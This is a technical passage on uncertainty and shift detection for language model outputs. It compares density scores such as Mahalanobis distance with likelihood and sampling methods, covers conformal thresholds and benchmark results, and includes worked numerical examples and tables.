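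The pooled column can overstate how well a score ranks summaries within a dataset, because 75% of the 79,800 pairs formed by the 400 summaries compare summaries from different datasets. A score can do well on those pairs just by separating the datasets, provided that the model does worse on the less familiar ones. Input RMD, for example, had a τ close to zero on three of the four datasets but 0.336 after pooling, because it scored dialogues as unfamiliar and summaries of dialogues were usually bad.

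So the pooled gain from 0.300 to 0.422 applies to a system that receives equal numbers of all four kinds of text. If nearly all the articles come from the BBC, the first column is a better guide, and neither combination beat perplexity in that column.

### Predicting the quality of translations

For translation, Ren and colleagues measured quality with BLEURT on 1,000 sentence pairs from each of ten test sets, including held-out familiar data. Perplexity held up better under shift than it did in summarization. The rank sum here uses input RMD:

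| Score | Familiar | Koran | IT texts | All ten pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.309 | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.286 |
| Input RMD | 0.147 | −0.071 | −0.060 | 0.195 |
| Rank sum | 0.321 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.361 |
| Linear regression | 0.318 | 0.180 | 0.119 | 0.352 |

Adding RMD improved the pooled result but made the ranking worse within the Koran and IT sets. The Koran sentences had the worst translations, and RMD correctly scored them among the least familiar. Within the Koran set, however, RMD tended slightly to give better scores to worse translations. A developer whose users translate only religious texts would do better with perplexity alone.

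After pooling, the rank sum also did slightly better than COMET (τ = 0.336), a separate quality-estimation model trained on human ratings.

### What happens as the system abstains more often

A quality-against-abstention curve shows the practical benefit by plotting the average quality of the outputs the system returns against the share it withholds (the abstention rate). The PRR is also based on this average quality.

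In summarization, at almost every abstention rate, the combined scores gave the highest human ratings and output RMD alone came next, ahead of perplexity and the NLI score. The area under the curve was 0.458 for perplexity, 0.474 for output RMD, 0.478 for the rank sum and 0.481 for the regression. All four areas are below the average rating of 0.537, so the curves must cover only part of the range of abstention rates, and only the differences between the areas are meaningful.

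In translation, perplexity was better than RMD until the system abstained on about 65% of the sentences, and RMD was better after that. The rank sum had an area of 0.647, against 0.627 for perplexity and 0.623 for input RMD.

Ren and colleagues also counted how many texts from each dataset remained as the abstention rate rose. The rank sum rejected Reddit stories and SamSum dialogues first. It kept nearly all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until the abstention rate passed 30%, and rejected BBC articles last. In translation, it rejected the Koran, noisy Reddit comments and subtitles first, and familiar sentences and legal texts last. This order roughly follows average output quality, so much of the benefit again comes from recognizing whole datasets on which the model does badly. RMD's failure to detect legal texts as shifted helped here, because the system translated them well.

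### Adding percentile ranks

Perplexity and RMD have very different scales, so adding the raw values would let one of them dominate. The rank sum avoids this by converting each score to a percentile rank. With $R(x)$ for the position of output $x$ in a list of $N$ outputs, sorted from best to worst,

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = 100\,\frac{R(x)}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \mathrm{PR}_{\text{perplexity}}(x) + \mathrm{PR}_{\text{RMD}}(x)$$

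This requires no graded examples, but it gives both scores equal weight, and a very good rank on one can cancel a very bad rank on the other. Take five invented summaries, where rank 5 is the most suspicious and A is a fluent piece of boilerplate written for a shifted article:

| Summary | Perplexity rank | RMD rank | Sum of percentile ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (boilerplate) | 1 | 5 | 120 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 60 |
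| C | 3 | 2 | 100 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 140 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 180 |

If the system abstains on two summaries, it rejects D and E and shows the boilerplate to the user. It would reject the same two using perplexity alone, but would reject A first using RMD alone.

Real boilerplate may be easier to detect. Two of the three CNN and Daily Mail summaries with the worst rank sums in the study were "All images are copyrighted". The third was a vague sentence about a television drama, which raters scored at 0.4. Still, a developer who knows a system tends to produce confident boilerplate could reject any output with an extreme RMD before computing the sum.

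A live system handles requests one at a time, so instead of ranking them against each other, it can rank each score against stored scores from held-out texts. These should include some shifted texts. Otherwise, every article with an RMD score above the stored range gets a percentile of 100, and the sum no longer distinguishes a slight shift from a large one.

### Learning the weights

A linear regression can learn how much weight to give each score. Ren and colleagues trained one on perplexity and the input and output density scores, using a random 10% of the data. It did about as well as the rank sum, slightly better on summaries and slightly worse on translations, so training on graded examples brought little benefit.

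The summarization regression was also trained to predict an imperfect target, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.474 on BBC articles to 0.226 on CNN articles, while human ratings fell only from 0.70 to 0.62. Part of the drop in ROUGE-1 reflects a difference in style, because CNN reference summaries have several sentences and the model writes one. The regression may therefore score summaries of unfamiliar articles lower than their quality justifies.

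The SATRMD+MSP regression of Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues uses the raw sequence probability as a feature, but this is practically zero for any long answer. A 100-token answer has a sequence probability of about 0.00003 if each token has probability 0.9, and about 0.0000000002 if each has probability 0.8. A linear regression can hardly use the difference between two numbers so close to zero. Their logarithms, −10.5 and −22.3, are clearly different, so the log probability would be a better feature for long answers.

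### Hybrid uncertainty quantification

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, proposed hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. HUQ treats familiar and unfamiliar cases differently. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues adapted it to text generation, with $U_1$ as 1 minus the sequence probability and $U_2$ as a density-based score:

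1. If $U_2$ is at or below a threshold $\delta_{\min}$, the answer counts as familiar. HUQ then ignores density and uses the rank of $U_1$ among the familiar held-out answers.
2. If a familiar answer's $U_1$ is above a second threshold, $\delta_{\max}$, the answer counts as ambiguous. HUQ then uses the rank of $U_1$ among all held-out answers, which is a larger number.
3. If the answer is unfamiliar, HUQ uses $(1-\alpha)R(U_2) + \alpha R(U_1)$, where both ranks are among all held-out answers.

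The developer tunes the two thresholds and $\alpha$ on graded examples. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out answers, of which 600 are familiar, $\alpha$ is 0.3, and $\delta_{\max}$ corresponds to a likelihood rank of 900. High ranks are suspicious:

| Answer | Density rank | Likelihood rank | Plain average | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, moderately doubtful | 300 | 700 (420 among familiar answers) | 500 | 420 |
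| Familiar, very doubtful | 200 | 950 | 575 | 950 |
| Unfamiliar, confident | 950 | 100 | 525 | 695 |

The plain average gives the three answers similar scores. HUQ separates them because an ordinary density rank cannot offset a very low likelihood, and high confidence only partly offsets an unusual hidden state.

The 2026 benchmark by Agnimo and colleagues uses the name HUQ for a simpler rule that averages the percentile ranks of perplexity and MD (or RMD), computed against the training examples, with no thresholds or tuned weight. This average is half the rank sum, apart from the choice of examples to rank against. The benchmark therefore did not test the original HUQ.

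Its results also suggest that the density score had almost no effect on the combined score. The MD version had the same average AUROC as perplexity to two decimal places on all four tasks, although MD alone was at or below chance and averaging it in should have lowered the result. The small reference set is a likely explanation. With so few examples for so many dimensions, nearly every new answer lies farther from the fitted density than the training examples do and gets an MD percentile of 100. Adding the same number to every answer leaves perplexity's ranking unchanged. Computing the percentiles from examples not used in the fit would avoid this.

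Distance can also set the weights without contributing to the score itself. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) does this with Hybrid Back-Off, which mixes MSP with SAPLMA, the classifier trained on hidden states. The weights depend on $R$, the new example's MD rank divided by the number of examples ranked. The weight on MSP is $R + 0.5$ up to $R = 0.5$, and 1 beyond that. An example at $R = 0.2$ gets 70% of its score from MSP and 30% from the classifier. The reasoning is that a trained classifier is least reliable far from its training data. But about half of ordinary examples have an $R$ above 0.5, so the method uses only MSP for those too.

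### When combining hurts

If the density score carries no information about quality on the data at hand, adding it to a useful likelihood score only adds noise. A simple model shows how much this can cost. Suppose the two scores are independent, follow bell curves with equal spread among both right and wrong answers, and enter the sum with equal weight. Likelihood alone has an AUROC of 0.76:

| AUROC of density alone | AUROC of the sum |
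|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 |

The sum of the two scores beats likelihood alone only once the density score reaches about 0.62 on its own. With ideal weights, the combination would never do worse than likelihood, because the density score's weight could be zero, but a developer has to estimate the weights from limited data.

The results of Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues show that learned combinations can fail as well. These are PRRs for SATMD, the version without a background density. The quality measure is accuracy for MMLU and AlignScore for the others:

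| Dataset and model | SATMD | MSP | Regression on both | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 | 0.623 | 0.405 | 0.836 | 0.552 |
| MMLU, Gemma 2 | 0.657 | 0.784 | 0.320 | 0.784 |
| SciQ, Llama 3.1 | 0.385 | 0.582 | 0.178 | 0.577 |
| PubMedQA, Gemma 2 | 0.076 | −0.214 | 0.297 | −0.225 |

On MMLU, the same regression method did much better than either score alone with one model and much worse than both with the other. HUQ stayed close to MSP in three of the four cases. That kept it from doing badly on SciQ, where likelihood was the better score, but not on PubMedQA, where more confident answers tended to be worse. The regression probably did well on PubMedQA because, unlike HUQ, it can give likelihood a negative weight.

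Before combining the scores, a developer should therefore test each one separately on graded outputs from every important kind of input. A test that pools the inputs could hide the problem, as it did with the Koran. If the density score ranks outputs no better than chance within each kind, and the model does about equally well on every kind, likelihood alone is the better choice.

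## Setting a threshold and running the detector

A density score ranks texts, and a running system needs a threshold to determine which ones to flag. The developer can set a threshold for shift alarms using only familiar texts, but predicting the quality of an answer also requires graded answers.

### A threshold for shift alarms

Developers usually set the threshold at a high quantile of the scores of familiar texts that were not used to fit the density. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of 1,000 such scores, 50 of them lie above it, so about 5% of future familiar texts should raise a false alarm. Reusing the fitting texts would set the threshold too low, because their scores are lower than those of new texts. The quantile controls only the false-alarm rate. To measure how many shifted texts the threshold catches, developers need examples of the shifts that matter.

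Conformal p-values apply the same idea to each text. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analysed them for detecting outliers. For a distance $s$ and held-out distances $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

If 19 of 999 held-out texts score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.02. Flagging every text with $p \le 0.05$ gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on average, even if the density fits badly, for example because the hidden states are far from Gaussian. However, a bad fit makes the detector miss more shifts.

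The guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that new familiar texts come from the same source as the held-out ones, under the same conditions. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a method tested on phishing and spam emails, gives a bound for when this fails. The bound uses the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. If this distance is ε, the false-alarm rate can rise from α to as much as α + ε, so a distance of 0.1 could turn a 5% rate into 15%. According to the paper, examples that people have confirmed as legitimate are also not a random sample.

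The false-alarm rate stays within its target only on average across held-out sets, and each developer has only one set. Bates and colleagues explain that the actual rate for a given set follows a beta distribution. For a target of 5%, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points with 99 held-out texts and 0.7 with 999. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) lowers the cut-off until the rate stays within the target with a chosen probability. With 999 texts, a cut-off of about 0.041 keeps the rate at or below 5% with 90% probability.

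Shifted texts in the held-out set make the threshold too high. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why they make conformal p-values too conservative. Suppose 40 of 1,000 logged requests are attacks, and these have the highest scores. Only 10 ordinary requests then score above the 95th percentile, so the false-alarm rate is about 1% instead of the intended 5%, and the detector misses milder shifts.

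### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when shifts are rare. Take 10,000 requests, of which 2% are shifted, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate that catches 80% of shifts:

| Requests | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 200 | 160 |
| Familiar | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 |

About one in four alarms is real (160 of 650). A detection rate of 80% is fairly optimistic for subtle shifts. When Hofmann and colleagues repeated Ren and colleagues' summarization tests in 2026, input RMD caught only 37% of CNN and Daily Mail articles at this false-alarm rate. With that detection rate, about one alarm in eight would be real.

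A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more shifts. If it lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 60%, there would be 120 real alarms and 98 false ones.

A team that reviews requests in batches can instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases to a chosen level $q$. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the batch's $m$ p-values, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest is at most $qi/m$, and flags the requests with the $i$ smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected share at or below $q$, even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out set. Flagging 200 of 10,000 requests with $q$ = 0.2 requires the 200th smallest p-value to be at most 0.004. With 99 held-out texts, no p-value can be below 0.01, so this approach needs a much larger held-out set.

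### From a score to expected quality

A p-value of 0.01 means that a text is unusual, which says little about whether the answer is good. For that, the developer grades a set of answers and learns how quality varies with the score. Vashurin and colleagues compared four ways to convert an uncertainty score into a confidence between 0 and 1:

- Linear scaling stretches the scores to fit the range.
- Quantile scaling uses the share of calibration answers with a higher uncertainty.
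- Binning groups the calibration answers by score and uses each group's average quality.
- Isotonic calibration fits a curve on which expected quality always falls as uncertainty rises.

The isotonic method sorts the graded answers by score and merges neighbours whenever quality rises with score instead of falling. It places each merged group's average quality at the group's centre and draws straight lines between the points. Suppose five answers have scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and qualities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. The third answer has a higher quality than the second, so the two merge into one point with score 25 and quality 0.7. A new answer with a score of 30 then has an expected quality of 0.6. A developer who wants an expected quality of at least 0.5 would withhold answers that score above 35.

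Binning and isotonic calibration predicted quality better than linear or quantile scaling for almost all the uncertainty scores. Isotonic calibration also preserved the ranking, changing the PRR by at most 0.001 for 22 of 23 scores. Binning can reorder answers, and it changed the PRR by up to 0.78. The largest change was an improvement in a score based on asking the model whether its own answer is true. The raw score probably ranked answers backwards, which binning can correct but isotonic calibration can't. The PRR comparison did not include density scores.

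If a density score is unrelated to quality, or ranks answers backwards, the isotonic curve is nearly flat and assigns every answer about the average quality. A flat curve is therefore a sign that the score is not useful for estimating quality.

The curve also depends on the mix of texts in the calibration set. If the unfamiliar texts in that set mostly led to bad outputs, the curve will underestimate output quality for unfamiliar texts that the model handles well, such as the 2014 news sentences in the translation experiments.

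### Computing and memory cost

Most of the cost of MD comes from the inverse covariance matrix. With 4,096 dimensions it has 16.8 million entries, and scoring one vector takes about one multiplication per entry. A forward pass of an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, about one for each parameter. These are the costs for a model with 32 layers and 32-bit matrices:

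| Score | Multiplications | Matrix storage |
|---|---|---|
| MD of an averaged vector, one layer | 17 million per text | 67 MB |
| ATMD, one layer | 17 million per token | 67 MB |
| ATMD, all layers | 0.54 billion per token | 2.1 GB |
| ATRMD, all layers | 1.07 billion per token | 4.3 GB |

By this count, ATMD at all layers adds about 7% to the work of generating a token, and ATRMD about 13%.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues measured the actual running time with Llama 3.1 8B on a cluster of six Nvidia H100 processors. HUQ-SATRMD added 5.3% and SATRMD+MSP added 7.6%. Both need the same distances, so the gap between them may be mostly measurement noise. The sampling-based detectors, with five samples per input, added far more:

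| Method | Added running time |
|---|---|
| HUQ-SATRMD | 5.3% |
| SATRMD+MSP | 7.6% |
| Lexical similarity (word overlap between samples) | 315% |
| Semantic entropy | 350% |
| SAR (weights tokens and samples by relevance) | 700% |

An overhead of 350% means that each request takes 4.5 times as long.

Computing a density score also requires less memory reading if the software waits until the answer is complete. When a model writes one answer at a time, the processor reads all the parameters for every token, about 16 GB in 16-bit form. Scoring each token immediately with ATRMD would add 4.3 GB per token, or 27%. Waiting lets the software read each matrix once and score all the tokens together. The hidden states have to stay in memory until then, but they take only about 26 MB for 50 tokens.

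### Low-rank shortcuts

A low-rank approximation stores only the $r$ directions in which the reference vectors vary most and treats all the others as having the same variance $\sigma^2$. With $a_j$ for a new vector's deviation along direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ for the variance there,

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j} + \frac{\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2-\sum_{j=1}^{r}a_j^2}{\sigma^2}$$

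With $r$ = 100, this takes about 410,000 multiplications per vector, a fortieth of the number the full computation needs, and the directions for all 32 layers fit in 52 MB. The first sum alone is MD after PCA. The second term restores some sensitivity to deviations outside the 100 directions and adds almost no computation.

RDE also works with 100 dimensions, but its kernel PCA compares each new vector with every reference vector. That takes about 4 million multiplications with 1,000 reference vectors. With 20,000 it takes 82 million, five times as many as full MD.

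### Who can use a density score

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, or a company that runs its own closed model, can read the model's hidden states. Most closed-model services give customers only text and sometimes token probabilities. For these services, *LM-Polygraph* offers only methods that work from the generated text.

A customer could run a small open model over the same text and score that model's hidden states. This is reasonable for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which only requires checking whether the text resembles earlier requests. It is riskier for detecting errors, because the small model's hidden states may not reflect what the original model had learned. Vashurin and colleagues object to the similar practice of judging one model's text by another model's token probabilities, because the second model might have generated something quite different.

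### Monitoring for faults

A detector can keep producing plausible numbers after its threshold has stopped being valid. These are the most likely faults:

| Fault | What the operator notices | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The score tracks length | Alarms concentrate on very short or very long texts | Compare false-alarm rates for familiar texts in several length bands |
| A new chat template or model version | All scores move at once | Rescore a fixed set of stored texts |
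| Stale reference data | Alarms increase slowly | Check the p-values of recent requests that a person judged ordinary |
| One language always raises alarms | Most alarms come from that language | Translate the same ordinary requests into every supported language and compare scores |
| Shifted texts in the held-out set | Few alarms, even for obvious shifts | Read the highest-scoring held-out texts |

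For the fixed set, the developer should store answers along with prompts and run the model over both, because generating new answers would change the output scores even if nothing was wrong. With the same model and template, the scores should match the old ones apart from rounding. This test also helps explain a sudden rise in alarms, which comes from a software change if the stored texts' scores have changed and from a change in traffic if they haven't.

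Once the developer refits the density for a new model or template, the old threshold no longer applies. *ConformalGuard* recommends freezing the updated scorer, collecting fresh legitimate examples, scoring them and recomputing the ranks, all before deployment.

The test for stale data uses conformal p-values. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) points out that these must be spread evenly between 0 and 1 on normal data, so an uneven spread is direct evidence that exchangeability has failed. Suppose a reviewer picks 500 recent requests at random and finds them all ordinary. About 25 of these requests should have p-values of 0.05 or less, with a standard deviation of about 6 if the held-out set has 999 texts. A count of 45 would be a strong reason to collect new reference data.

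Combining all the p-values into one overall test is less safe. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, assumes that they are independent, but here they all depend on the same held-out texts. Bates and colleagues calculated that a Fisher test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5% when there are three times as many new texts as held-out ones.

An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for one group. If 90% of ordinary requests are in English with a false-alarm rate of 3%, and 10% are in French with a rate of 23%, the overall rate is 5%. One remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks claims made by AI agents managing energy supplies, does this for six types of claim, which gives each type its own false-alarm guarantee. A developer could do the same for languages or length bands, but each group would need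 enough held-out texts. Separate thresholds make the false-alarm rates equal but don't make the score better at detecting shifts within a language. If detection in French remains poor, the developer needs more French reference data or a separate French density.

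## Comparing accuracy with likelihood and sampling methods

A threshold is useful only if its score ranks outputs well. Three large comparisons published between 2024 and 2026 tested density scores against sequence likelihood and sampling-based detectors. Plain density scores, computed from averaged vectors, did badly in all three. In the 2025 study, a token-level version trained on graded answers did better on average than every other method.

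### How sampling-based detectors measure disagreement

Most sampling-based detectors use a natural language inference model to measure how much $K$ sampled answers disagree. For each pair of answers, this model estimates whether one follows from the other.

Suppose a chat model gives five answers to the question of when a politician took office: "1994", "1994", "In 1994", "1997" and "2001". The first three mean the same thing, so there are three groups of meanings:

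| Method | What it computes | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Number of semantic sets | The number of groups | 3 |
| Label probability | 1 minus the share of the most common wording | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy from counts | Entropy of the groups' shares (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) | 0.95 |
| Degree matrix | 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs | 0.56 |

The degree-matrix value is based on a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups. This makes 11 of the 25 pairs similar, including each answer paired with itself. Real similarities lie between 0 and 1, so this score can reflect partial agreement, while the number of sets is always a whole number.

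When token probabilities are available, semantic entropy uses them as well. With $C_m$ for the $m$-th group of answers, Vashurin and colleagues define it as

$$U_{\mathrm{SE}} = -\sum_{m}\frac{|C_m|}{K}\,\log\sum_{y\in C_m}P(y\mid x)$$

If no two answers share a meaning, each group contains one answer and the formula reduces to the average negative log-probability of the samples, so grouping adds nothing. This is likely with long answers, since two long texts rarely make exactly the same statements.

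Other detectors measure or use similarity differently. Lexical similarity counts shared words. Eccentricity places the answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together, and measures how far they lie from their centre. SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") gives more weight to the probabilities of tokens whose removal would change the meaning, and it raises the probability of a sample that resembles other likely samples.

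All these scores rely on disagreement between samples, so they miss a mistake that the model makes in every sample. Most of them also describe the prompt rather than the answer shown, so in the example the score would be the same whether the user saw "1994" or "2001". The scores are also hard to apply to individual claims in a long answer because, as Vashurin and colleagues point out, another sample may not mention the claim at all.

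### The 2024 benchmark: averaged vectors

Vashurin and colleagues tested two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, neither tuned to follow instructions. They used seven datasets covering question answering (CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8k), one-sentence summaries (XSum), and translation from French and German. They tested on up to 2,000 examples for most datasets and fitted the density methods on 1,000 training examples per dataset. MD used the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the generated tokens. The paper refers readers to its code for the generation settings.

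These are the average PRRs. HUQ-MD is a hybrid of likelihood and MD:

| Score | Questions, Stable LM | Questions, Mistral | Summaries and translations, Stable LM | Summaries and translations, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Perplexity | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Degree matrix | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| SAR | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
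| MD | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| RMD | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| RDE | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

For questions, MSP did as well as the best sampling method, so generating extra answers would have helped very little. For summaries and translations, sampling was clearly better. The density scores were close to useless for both groups of tasks, except on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. There, MD had a PRR of 0.29 with Stable LM and 0.38 with Mistral, compared with 0.35 and 0.47 for MSP.

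The good results of the hybrid method, HUQ-MD, on question answering come mostly from likelihood. On CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, it always scored within 0.01 of perplexity. On GSM8k, the only one of the four datasets where MD was informative, it scored 0.50 and 0.48, while perplexity alone scored 0.43 and 0.31.

Sampling methods are weak on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU with Stable LM, the degree matrix scored 0.35 and MSP scored 0.52. Vashurin and colleagues attribute this to the short answers and limited options, which leave little room for samples to differ. With GPT-4o-mini, which they treated as a service that returns only text, the best sampling methods scored 0.32 on MMLU, while asking the model for several guesses and then for its confidence in them scored 0.44.

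Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the outputs by length in characters, with about the same number of outputs in each group. The PRRs here use AlignScore as the quality measure and cover all the datasets and both models:

| Characters | MSP | Degree matrix | MD | RMD | RDE | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.12 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
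| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.74 | −0.48 | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.71 | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.77 | −0.23 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.78 | −0.18 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.63 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Likelihood seems to work well for very short outputs and sampling for longer ones, while density seems to work well for neither. The hybrid falls close to zero for outputs longer than 24 characters.

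These numbers may be inflated, though, because the groups seem to pool outputs from different datasets. The degree matrix scores 0.77 for outputs of 86 to 138 characters, a length typical of both the summaries and the translations, but its PRR with AlignScore within each of those datasets was only 0.21 to 0.31. The summaries averaged an AlignScore of 0.03 or 0.07, depending on the model, and the translations averaged 0.81 to 0.85. A detector that only distinguishes summaries from translations would therefore get a high PRR in the pooled group.

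Pooling probably makes MD look worse than it is. Its PRR is −0.23 in the same pooled group but between 0.03 and 0.10 within each summary and translation dataset. If each dataset has its own fitted density, distances from different datasets are on different scales, so ranking them together means little. Within the datasets, MD is still nearly uninformative, but it is not worse than random.

### The 2025 study: token-level scores trained on graded answers

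Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues compared their scores with 12 others on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using the eleven datasets described earlier, with up to 2,000 test examples from each. Sampling-based methods used five samples per prompt. Five of the datasets had two quality measures, ROUGE-L and AlignScore, so there were 16 sets of PRRs.

The table gives each method's average rank over these 16 comparisons, where 1 is the best and 14 the worst possible. The two density-based entries combine token-level RMD with likelihood:

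| Method | Learns from graded answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATRMD+MSP | Yes | 2.94 | 3.31 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | Yes | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 5.50 | 5.19 |
| SAR | No | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| Degree matrix | No | 7.19 | 7.69 |
| Perplexity | No | 7.38 | 6.81 |
| MSP | No | 7.81 | 8.81 |
| Lexical similarity | No | 7.81 | 7.00 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 8.38 | 7.19 |
| Factoscope | Yes | 11.19 | 11.12 |

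The ranking of the leading methods is the same for both models, and the leading pair also need only one generation per prompt. But their lead was not uniform. These are the datasets on which a likelihood or sampling method beat both of them:

| Model | Dataset (quality measure) | Best likelihood or sampling method | SATRMD+MSP | HUQ-SATRMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | CNN and Daily Mail (AlignScore) | Perplexity, 0.242 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
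| Llama 3.1 | CNN and Daily Mail (ROUGE-L) | Perplexity, 0.150 | 0.135 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3.1 | CoQA (AlignScore) | SentenceSAR, 0.472 | 0.419 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 | TriviaQA (AlignScore) | Degree matrix, 0.714 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
| Gemma 2 | CNN and Daily Mail (AlignScore) | Semantic entropy, 0.128 | 0.058 | 0.063 |
| Gemma 2 | CNN and Daily Mail (ROUGE-L) | Lexical similarity, 0.085 | −0.048 | 0.034 |
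| Gemma 2 | MedQUAD (ROUGE-L) | Perplexity, 0.757 | 0.711 | 0.558 |
| Gemma 2 | CoQA (AlignScore) | MSP, 0.527 | 0.475 | 0.515 |
| Gemma 2 | MMLU (accuracy) | MSP, 0.784 | 0.769 | 0.759 |

In most of these cases, the density-based methods did only slightly worse. They clearly failed on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where their PRRs were close to zero.

An average rank also doesn't show why a method does badly. MSP came 13th or 14th in five of the 16 comparisons with Llama 3.1, and all five were on XSum, PubMedQA, or CNN/Daily Mail. It came second on SciQ and third on TruthfulQA. Its average rank of 7.81 would therefore mislead someone building a system for short factual questions.

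### What the labels contribute

SATRMD+MSP was trained on up to 5,000 graded answers per dataset, while most of the methods it was compared with used no graded answers. Its advantage over MSP or semantic entropy could therefore come from either the density features or the labels. Labels do not guarantee a good result, since Factoscope, a neural network trained with labels on several kinds of internal signals, came last.

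SAPLMA is a fairer comparison because it is also trained on graded answers and takes the model's hidden states directly as input. It has no likelihood feature, so it should be compared with SATRMD without likelihood. By the PRRs that Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues report, this version of SATRMD did better in 13 of 16 comparisons with Llama 3.1, but in only 7 of 16 with Gemma 2. The density features therefore clearly improved on a simple classifier for Llama 3.1 and roughly matched it for Gemma 2. Some of the difference may be because SATRMD used all the layers and SAPLMA used only the middle one.

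SATRMD without likelihood outperformed MSP in 10 of 16 comparisons with Llama 3.1 and 11 of 16 with Gemma 2. However, MSP did better on CoQA, SciQ and TriviaQA with both models, even though it needs no labels. It led by a wide margin on TriviaQA, scoring 0.687 against 0.394 with Llama 3.1 and 0.772 against 0.450 with Gemma 2. For short factual answers, likelihood seems to account for most of the combined score's performance.

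Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They say a limitation of the study is that they did not test larger models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, because they had limited computing resources.

### The 2026 benchmark: hallucination labels

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. All three models date from 2023. There were four tasks, each with about 2,000 test examples:

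- RAGTruth consists of summaries, answers about a passage and descriptions of structured data. Human annotators marked every passage that the context did not support, and an answer with at least one such passage counts as hallucinated.
- PreciseWikiQA consists of short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, answered without access to it.
- LongWiki asks for long answers. A language model splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
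- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist. An answer counts as an error if the model fails to reject the false premise.

The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three models. Output length is the number of tokens in the answer, with longer answers counted as more suspicious. Claim-conditioned probability is the likelihood score designed to exclude uncertainty about wording.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
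|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| MSP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Degree matrix | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| MD | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| RMD | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| RDE | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
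| HUQ-MD | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The density scores were no better than guessing on PreciseWikiQA, although that was the easiest task for most other methods. They were usually worse than guessing on the other three tasks, so they were often among the benchmark's five worst scores.

Sampling methods worked well only for short factual questions. On RAGTruth, semantic entropy and the version that does not group answers by meaning both had an AUROC of 0.42, which fits the earlier point that grouping adds little when answers are long. Counting tokens beat both semantic entropy and the degree matrix by a wide margin on this dataset.

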